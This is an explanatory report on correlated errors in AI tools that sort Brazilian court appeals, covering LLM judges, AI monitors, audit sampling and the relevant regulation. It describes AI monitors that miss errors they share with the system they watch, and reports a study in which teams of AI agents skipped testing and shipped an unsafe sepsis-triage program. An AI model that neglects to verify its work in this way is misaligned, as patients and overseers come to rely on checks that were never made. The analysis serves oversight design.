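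On HELM, choosing two very accurate models increased the overlap in errors far more than choosing two from the same company. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A court therefore can't rule out such overlap just by checking that the models come from different suppliers.

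### When one model judges another

A second model can also act as a judge, deciding whether the first one's answer is correct. If both models would make the same mistake, the judge will approve it. Kim and colleagues simulated this by treating one model's answers as the answer key. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong.

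Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Their similarity measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts as close to one that is 49% sure of it.

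In one study, nine AI judges marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, because an accurate model resembles an accurate judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, and that they could measure similarity only on multiple-choice questions. According to *Three Ceilings* (2026), a later audit by Kuai and colleagues also found that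 judges endorse too many answers from models whose behaviour is closely tied to their own.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

### What newer tests found

The same pattern appears in newer, much stronger models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right in 91–93% of 400 cases, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means a second model repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

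The study also partly answers the baseline objection. Hossain and colleagues used smaller models to measure how hard each case was, so a fault shared only by the strongest models could not make a case look hard. On these 400 cases, the correlation among six strong models hardly changed after this adjustment (0.465 before and 0.467 after). However, different cases may be hard for small and large models.

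Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar estimate with a different method. They used simple classifiers, called probes, to judge whether statements were true from the internal activity of 15 models. When the better probe was wrong, a second probe disagreed with it 39% to 43% of the time, depending on the type of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers, so the probes shared fewer errors only because they were more accurate.

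Even when many models all agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same kind of task in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* and still got the equivalent of only about two independent votes.

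Low correlation also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), a majority vote among three models beat the best single member in 10% of the groups on one benchmark, 5% on another and under 1% on a third. But every group had questions that the best member got wrong and another member got right. Two weaker models can outvote a correct one, but if a court sends every disagreement to a person, it can still benefit from the model that was right.

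### Ten copies of one forecaster

Running the same model several times adds even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against each other. The copies could differ because the program picks words partly at random. Across four small models tested this way, errors from two copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. With 40 copies of Llama, the figure was only about 1.5. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

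The agents answered two-option questions about common misconceptions rather than forecasting real events. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that such questions may increase the correlation.

Some researchers attribute much of the correlation to *preference optimization*, a training stage that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. When Hossain and colleagues tried a related training method on three small models, the correlation between the models fell slightly. The results may be compatible, since training can make a model more consistent with itself without making it more like other models.

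In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

This figure probably overstates how much the models' faults overlap. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7 although neither made a mistake. Some correlation between good forecasters' errors is therefore unavoidable.

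Spiro then tested whether AI errors had influenced human forecasts. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he checked whether the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. They did, but the movement was explained by both the forecasts and the answers being closer to the truth. Any further effect of the models was too small to distinguish from zero.

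The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it is weak evidence that no errors passed from chatbots to forecasters. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters, who may copy a chatbot less readily than most people. Another result suggests that people's errors also influence models. Before ChatGPT existed, the community already tended to overestimate the same subjects that the models later did, perhaps because the models learned from what people had written. This comparison covered only five subject areas.

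### Choosing a different kind of model

Using a second model from another developer may help only a little. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The share depends on how often each model is wrong as well as on how correlated their errors are.

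Other studies found even smaller differences between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports error correlations of about 0.65 on rough numerical estimates, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers.

Mixing strong and weak models has a larger effect. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of strong models and those of small, openly available ones. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time. Using the study's averages, we can estimate what each kind of partner would do for a strong model that makes 80 errors in 1,000 comparisons:

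| Second model | Error rate | ρ | Errors exposed | Cases a person must read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another strong model | 8% | 0.56 | about 32 | about 65 |
| A small model | 34% | 0.07 | about 44 | about 350 |

The weak second model exposes more errors than the strong one, but a person has to read more than five times as many cases to find them. The first model got about half of the cases flagged by the strong model wrong, compared with about one in eight of those flagged by the weak model. A reviewer who sees so many false alarms may stop taking the flags seriously.

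Replacing one or two strong but redundant models with lower-ranked ones can make a voting panel more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them with models ranked 15th or lower. This raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25–56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding such a combination requires cases with known answers, so a court would first have to build a reliable test set.

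None of these studies compares a language model with a word-weight classifier like the 2020 version of VICTOR. Those two might share fewer errors, since a language model can take account of word order and negation, which VICTOR's method discarded. But this can't be assumed, because in the test by Freire and colleagues, three different types of classifier chose the wrong theme for the same decision.

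### Giving the models different inputs

Two models that read the same faulty text can fail for the same reason. If the OCR program drops the sentence about the nurse's enacted raise, no model reading its output can find it. A court could give the second model the original page images, or the lower court's judgment instead of the appeal. This targets a cause of shared error that changing the supplier doesn't remove, but the studies above don't test it.

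Changing only the instructions seems to reduce the correlation less. Kohli reworded the question and reversed the order of the possible answers, and the correlation hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step increased it from 0.39 to 0.46. Begin and colleagues gave each copy of a model a different role, such as a sceptic or a subject expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, but ten copies were still worth only about two independent forecasters.

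### Training models to fail separately

Developers can also try to train models that are less likely to fail together. Cohen and colleagues study how to produce several accurate models from one dataset while reducing the chance that all of them fail on the same case. The simplest method splits the data into separate random samples and trains one model on each, which gives a single court the same protection as several courts with independent samples.

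Dividing the training data among three models, for example, leaves each with only a third of it, which may raise each model's chance of error. Keeping them as accurate as a single model trained on all the data can require three times as much data.

The other method retrains on the same data with different random choices. It works when those choices caused the failure, so that another run would often get the case right. In that case, Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of all the runs failing together falls exponentially with the number of runs, if the training method is *replicable*. A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples as long as the random choices stay fixed. Most of the variation between models therefore comes from the random choices, which the developer can change without collecting more data.

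Neither method helps if the dataset contains no cases of the relevant kind. For a kind that occurs once in 10,000 appeals, the court needs about 46,000 appeals to reduce the risk of having none to 1%, and another 23,000 for each further tenfold reduction. More data can't correct a label that staff consistently get wrong.

### People as the second check

A person may be a better second check than another model, even if the person makes as many mistakes. If an analyst and a model are each wrong on 10% of appeals and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the analyst will repeat 19% of the model's errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the analyst would repeat 55% of them.

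Nobody has published the correlation between VICTOR's errors and those of the STF's analysts. Kohli's comparison suggests that people's errors are less correlated with each other than models' errors are, but it doesn't measure the correlation between people and models. In a court that correlation could be high, because the model learned from labels that staff had chosen. Automation bias would raise it further, since an analyst who sees the model's suggestion first is no longer answering independently. Having analysts choose a theme before they see VICTOR's suggestion would avoid automation bias, but not the correlation that comes from training on staff labels.

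### Teams of AI agents that review each other

Review can also fail because nobody takes responsibility for the result as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers measured safety by the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

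A team of one manager and eight programmers running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 59 percentage points lower on safety than a single agent using the same model. Two older models had gaps of about 35 points, and two others had small ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

The researchers then added reviewers. In some teams each programmer had a separate reviewer, in others the programmers reviewed each other, and in others the manager reviewed everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some of the models.

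Correlated misreadings can't explain this result, because a single copy of the same model did better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap in the sepsis task to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would miss patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference in safety scores. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

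The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. All five models were Anthropic's, so teams that mix developers may behave differently. The finding still matters for a court that adds a second model to its workflow, because the addition could reduce checking overall if the analyst assumes that the second model has checked the theme and the reviewer assumes that the analyst has.

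### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

Developers already use models to grade other models' answers, select training data and watch for harmful behaviour. People can read only a small part of this material, so they depend on the monitoring model to flag problems. But a low number of flags can mean that the monitored system rarely fails, or that the monitor misses the system's errors because it tends to make the same ones.

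Better models can make this ambiguity worse. Suppose a system and its monitor each err on 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3. A new generation halves the error rate, but the correlation rises to 0.6:

| | Old models | New models |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the two disagree | 12.6% | 3.8% |
| Cases where both are wrong | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Share of the system's errors the monitor exposes | 63% | 38% |

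The new models are better, with 70% fewer disagreements and 16% fewer hidden errors. But someone who judges safety by the disagreements will think it has improved much more than it has.

Reporting the correlation alone can mislead. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a group of judges with a shared bias would be wrong together more often. As they changed more of the answers, the correlation across the whole panel fell from 0.22 to 0.07, making the judges look more independent even though more of their majority decisions were wrong.

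Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models both a statement and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements both models accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 2% to 11% were. The check misses errors that are consistent, such as when both models wrongly accept that the public-pay thesis covers the nurse's appeal and reject the opposite statement.

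A monitor's misses can be clustered too. If it catches 95% of failures and the other 5% are all of one kind, a system could fail in that way thousands of times without the monitor flagging it.

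## How can clustered errors be found and put right?

Auditors can find a clustered error with fairly little work if they sample appeals by who filed them and how they are worded. They will often miss it if they use a simple random sample of the same size.

### Why a random sample is weak

Suppose a model makes 1,000 scattered errors in 10,000 appeals. It also misassigns all 50 appeals from nurses whose raise the city council had already enacted. An auditor draws 300 appeals at random, so each nurse's appeal has a 3% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the 50 is about:

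0.97^50 = 22%

Even when the sample includes some of the misread nurses' appeals, the auditor may not notice the pattern. The sample will contain one or two of them on average, along with about 30 ordinary errors, so a misread pay claim can easily seem like another unrelated mistake. If the auditor needs to see three similar errors before suspecting a common cause, there is only a 19% chance that the sample contains enough.

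Enlarging the sample only slowly improves the chance of drawing the nurses' appeals. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs a sample of about 580 appeals to draw at least one of the nurses' and about 1,200 to draw at least three.

Random sampling is still the right way to estimate the overall error rate. If that rate is 10%, an estimate from a random sample of 300 appeals will usually be within 3.4 percentage points of the truth. A court should keep a random sample for that purpose and look for clusters separately.

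### Sampling by features the model did not assign

Drawing some appeals from each theme keeps common themes from crowding out rare ones, but it relies on the model's own labels to find the model's mistakes. If the 50 nurses' appeals are among 2,000 that the model put under public pay, a sample of five from that theme will contain none of them 88% of the time. Missed matches are even harder to find, because they are among all the appeals that the model left without a theme.

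It is better to group the appeals by features that don't depend on the model, such as the litigant, the law firm, the court of origin and the petition template. If one union filed all 50 nurses' appeals from the same template, those appeals form their own group, and a reviewer can find the mistake by reading any one of them.

More generally, suppose a share *q* of a large group is wrong. The number of appeals an auditor must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is:

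*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

| Share of the group that is wrong | Appeals to read |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 0.5% (the nurses among all 10,000 appeals) | 598 |

The last figure is slightly above 580 because the formula ignores the fact that the auditor never draws the same appeal twice.

One error doesn't prove that a whole group is wrong, since about one appeal in ten is wrong anyway. The court could therefore read five appeals from each of its 100 largest groups, and ten more from any group where at least two of the five are wrong. A group that is entirely wrong will always get the second reading, and a group that is half wrong will get it 81% of the time. About eight of 100 ordinary groups will also get it by chance.

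This comes to about 580 appeals, the same number that a random audit needs to draw a single nurse's appeal.

The method works only if the misread appeals share a feature the court can see. If 50 nurses hire 50 different lawyers, their appeals may not share a template. A specialist in public pay could then suggest features to search for, such as a citation of a municipal law that grants a raise. Badly scanned appeals should also form their own group. But some clusters will fit no group anyone has thought of, and the random sample is the only protection against those.

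### Reading appeals without the model's answer

Two lawyers should then assign a theme to each sampled appeal without seeing the model's suggestion, the analyst's choice or each other's answer. They need the original file, because a summary may omit the enacted raise. A third lawyer can settle disagreements, which also show where people find appeals hard to classify.

Before VICTOR, STF staff needed half an hour per appeal. At that rate, reading 580 appeals twice takes 580 hours, while sorting all 10,000 by hand would take 5,000 hours.

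Two lawyers from the same office may share the habit that caused the error, so one of them should come from elsewhere, such as another court or a public defender's office.

The court can also test the model on cases whose correct categories are known. A lawyer takes a closed appeal and writes a second version that differs only in whether the council had enacted the raise. If the model puts both versions under public pay, it has missed the distinction. Writing 20 pairs might take 40 hours, but the court can rerun them after every update with almost no extra work. However, the pairs test only distinctions that somebody has already thought of.

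Closed files can also test the human review. Suppose the court uses a copy of the system that cannot issue orders to give analysts 20 closed files with deliberately wrong suggestions, and the analysts accept 12. The true acceptance rate for wrong suggestions is then probably between 36% and 81%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than an ordinary override rate.

### Using overrides and successful challenges

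If the STF keeps the analysts' choices along with VICTOR's outputs, it could find some evidence of clustered errors without an audit. It could compare how often analysts override VICTOR across themes, templates and litigants. A high rate suggests that the model misreads that kind of appeal.

A rejection rate of zero can be just as informative. If analysts reject 5% of suggestions overall, the probability that they would reject none of the 200 in a group by chance is less than 0.01%. Either the group is unusually easy or the analysts are making the same mistake as the model. Having five of the cases read by someone who can't see the model's suggestions would usually show which.

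Each successful challenge needs a recorded reason, such as "the thesis does not cover enacted raises". The court could then search for similar cases once three challenges succeed for the same reason. In the earlier example of 50 independent challenges, this rule would start a search 99.9% of the time, compared with 64% without it. The rule helps much less if the judges share one view of the question.

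Recording reasons for the internal challenges to decisions of the STF's presidency would take only about 290 hours a year, at five minutes each and the 2018–2020 number of challenges. Collecting results from the courts of origin would be harder, because each court would have to report its successes to a common register.

A second model could add further warnings, but it would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

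### Preventing clusters in advance

A court can also prevent some clusters by limiting what it automates. The estimates below use the same half hour per reading:

| Measure | Example | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestion for unfamiliar appeals | 5% of 10,000 appeals | Up to 250 hours |
| Results for every theme | 60 appeals for each of 30 themes, two readers | 1,800 hours a year |
| Rare themes sorted by hand | 300 of 10,000 appeals | 150 hours |
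| Testing a new theme's wording | 40 past appeals, two readers | 40 hours per theme |

*Abstention* means the model makes no suggestion when it is unsure. In the simplest version, it abstains when a score is near the cut-off, for example between 0.3 and 0.7. This would have caught the enacted-raise appeals when they all scored 0.6, but not after retraining on uncorrected labels had raised their scores to 0.9. The model should therefore also abstain when an appeal looks unlike its training data. Even then, it could miss the nurse's appeal, which uses the same words as thousands of familiar ones.

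Reporting results by theme takes the most time of the four. Sorting a year of the STF's appeals by hand would take about 26,000 hours, and the 1,800 hours in the table are about 7% of that. Sixty appeals give only a rough estimate of precision, to within about 8 percentage points if the true value is 90%. To estimate recall, the court also needs appeals the model placed elsewhere, and the audit by litigant and template would supply some of these. The STF publishes no performance report, so even rough figures for each theme would be an improvement.

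For rare themes, it is hard to know which appeals to check by hand. A search based on the wording of the themes, like GLARE, can suggest candidates, but judging by its test on unfamiliar themes, it would miss almost a third of the appeals, and the analyst would need another way to find those.

Testing the wording of a theme can show whether its thesis leaves out a decisive fact. One lawyer could sort 40 past appeals using only the thesis, while another sorts the same appeals after reading the whole judgment. Half of the appeals should be near misses. If the lawyers keep disagreeing about the same kind of appeal, the justices can clarify the thesis before any software applies it. In the meantime, analysts have to sort the theme's appeals themselves, which would add 50 hours of work for every 100 appeals.

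I would put the audit by template and the paired test cases first, because they take the least effort for what they can find and work even when the model is confident. Abstention also takes little effort, but it is weakest against the plausible, confident errors that analysts are also likely to accept.

### Finding and reopening the affected cases

Once a court has found a clustered error, it has to find every case with the same fault. For each appeal, it needs a log of:

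- the version of the model and the text that the model read
- the suggested theme and its score
- the analyst's final choice and the order that followed

The court can then run a corrected model on the stored texts and list the appeals whose theme changes. The corrected model may still misread some appeals, so lawyers should also define the class of appeals in words, search for matches and read the results. If a search returns 3,000 appeals and 1,000 turn out to be affected, the reading takes about 1,500 hours.

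The next step is to notify both sides in each case. The nurse may not know that anything went wrong, and the city needs a chance to argue that the refusal was correct for other reasons. A panel could then hear a few sample cases, decide whether the thesis covers enacted raises, and apply its answer to the rest. High courts already use this procedure to group repetitive appeals, and here it would be used to undo a grouping.

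Reopening a case gives the nurse's appeal the individual reading it should have had, but many of these appeals would still fail. This weakens the objection that reopening the cases as a group would overturn a thousand judgments at once.

A more serious obstacle is that decisions become final. In the earlier example of 20 wrong refusals a week, about 540 were past the deadline by the time a challenge succeeded. The people affected would have only the separate action, which normally requires a deposit and has a two-year limit, so notifying them after that would be of little use.

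The winners also have a legitimate interest in keeping closed cases closed. In Australia and Michigan, the government could repair many of its errors by repaying money it had collected. But a Brazilian court that misapplies a theme doesn't hold the money, and the winner may be a city that has since spent it or a company that has closed its accounts.

I think the argument for reopening a case is strongest when the other side is a public body and the court's software caused the error. The loser did not cause the error and could hardly have discovered it. Congress could waive the deposit in such cases and count the two years from the court's notice. When both parties are private, the arguments for and against reopening are more evenly balanced, and compensation from the state might be fairer than taking back what the winner received.

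Finding the error sooner avoids much of this conflict. If an audit had found it after five weeks, the court would have issued 100 wrong refusals, and only about 40 would have been past the deadline. A court could also hold the draft orders for a large template group until lawyers have read five of the group's appeals. If the union filed all its appeals in the same week, the court could stop every wrong order by delaying the orders a few days. If the appeals arrived one at a time, the court would issue the first few wrong orders before anyone could see a pattern.

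### Brazil's Resolution 615

Brazil's main rules on AI in courts are in the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). According to Silveira, Ribeiro and Freitas (2025), in *Direito, governança e novas tecnologias IV*, the CNJ published it on 14 March 2025. It took effect 120 days later, in July, and courts had until March 2026 to make existing systems comply.

The duties depend on whether a tool is high-risk or low-risk, and the court that develops or buys the tool makes the first assessment. Three entries in the annex are relevant to precedent sorting:

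| Use | Risk |
|---|---|
| Classifying and grouping cases, under human supervision | Low |
| Detecting relevant precedents, without replacing human assessment | Low |
| Reaching conclusions about how a rule or precedent applies to specific facts | High |

Deciding whether the pay thesis covers a nurse with an enacted raise means applying a precedent to specific facts. If analysts accept nearly every theme the software suggests, its suggestions in effect determine the answer, even though a tool that only makes suggestions looks low-risk.

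A national AI committee can move a tool into the high-risk class. One criterion for revising the risk categories is whether harmful results are hard to reverse, especially if they trigger significant automatic steps in court cases. A wrong theme that leads to a standard return order seems to fit this criterion. The committee includes representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society, who can speak but not vote.

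The resolution requires high-risk tools to have regular audits, continuous monitoring and an impact assessment with public conclusions. Where technically possible, they must also have automatic logs that allow periodic accuracy checks. Low-risk tools need periodic monitoring and review, mainly to check that they still qualify as low-risk.

For both classes, courts must publish information on a system's performance and risk of error, and show which models and versions their electronic case systems use. They must also report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them. A thousand misassigned appeals would arguably count as an adverse event, since the definition includes harm to the provision of services, but the court would not have to report them until someone noticed the error.

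None of this requires a court to test for clustered errors. A court could publish one accuracy figure, have a person approve each suggestion and monitor for discrimination, and still misread every appeal based on an enacted raise. The resolution's preamble mentions auditing the "correlation between inputs and outputs", but that concerns how a system's results relate to its data, not whether its errors occur together.

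Two other provisions could make clustered errors worse or harder to repair. Courts are supposed to avoid building their own tool when another court already has a compatible one with the same purpose. This saves money but encourages courts to share models. And if a court cannot keep all its old training data, it may delete a dataset one year after replacing it, although a losing party can have two years to challenge a final judgment.

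The committee could easily close this gap without any new law, because the resolution lets it decide how to audit. It could require samples by litigant and template, and results broken down by theme. The bar association and public prosecutors can also petition the committee to consider an audit when there are signs that a system has violated fundamental rights.

A larger gap is that the resolution does not bind the STF, which runs VICTOR, because the court has held that the CNJ does not supervise it. Silveira and colleagues nevertheless compared VICTOR with the CNJ's previous resolution, from 2020, and concluded that the system was consistent with those rules but needed constant monitoring. They analysed the system's design and the legal texts but did not examine its errors.

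### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists the administration of justice among its high-risk uses, as the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions notes. The original 2024 text covers systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. It exempts some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, so it is unclear whether the Act would treat a tool that only sorts appeals into groups, such as Stuttgart's OLGA, as high-risk.

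These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same date for Annex III systems in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The date was moved because technical standards and national oversight bodies were not ready in time, according to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

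Once the rules apply, article 14 of the Act will require human oversight, including measures to make the people overseeing a system aware of automation bias. Article 15 will require an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and other articles cover representative data and automatic logs. A developer meeting these duties thoroughly might well test for clustered errors, but the Act does not expressly require it, and developers can easily read "appropriate level of accuracy" as one overall score. The delayed technical standards could still fill this gap.

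### The 2026 reform proposals

STF President Edson Fachin set up a study group on judicial reform in June 2026 (Martins, 2026, *Fachin cria grupo para estudar reforma do Judiciário*). The group first met on 24 June, according to Campos. Fachin wanted the main proposals by 15 November (Sputnik Brasil, 2026, *Fachin quer principais pontos da reforma do Judiciário concluídos até novembro*). By late August, the court had received contributions that included limits on the use of AI in decisions (Jornal de Brasília, 2026, *STF recebe propostas para reforma do Judiciário com limites para IA*).

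The same month, the lawyers' association AASP published detailed proposals for Brazil's high courts in *Cinco propostas da advocacia para a retomada da confiança nos tribunais superiores* (2026). It had surveyed more than 750 lawyers, and the use of AI in decisions was one of their five main concerns. The association wants the CNJ to update its resolution to require human supervision of every decision supported by an automated system. It also wants courts to record each system's version, parameters, training and error rate, and to give the parties a way to check how courts use these systems.

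AASP also asks the STF to overturn its own precedent, ADI 3.367, and accept CNJ oversight of its administrative acts. This could bring VICTOR under the same rules as other courts' tools. This proposal is the hardest to achieve, since the STF would have to agree to limit its own independence.

The records would help a court find the cases that a faulty version had sorted. But a single error rate could still hide a cluster of errors. The proposal would expose clusters much better if it required separate error rates for each theme and each large group of similar petitions.
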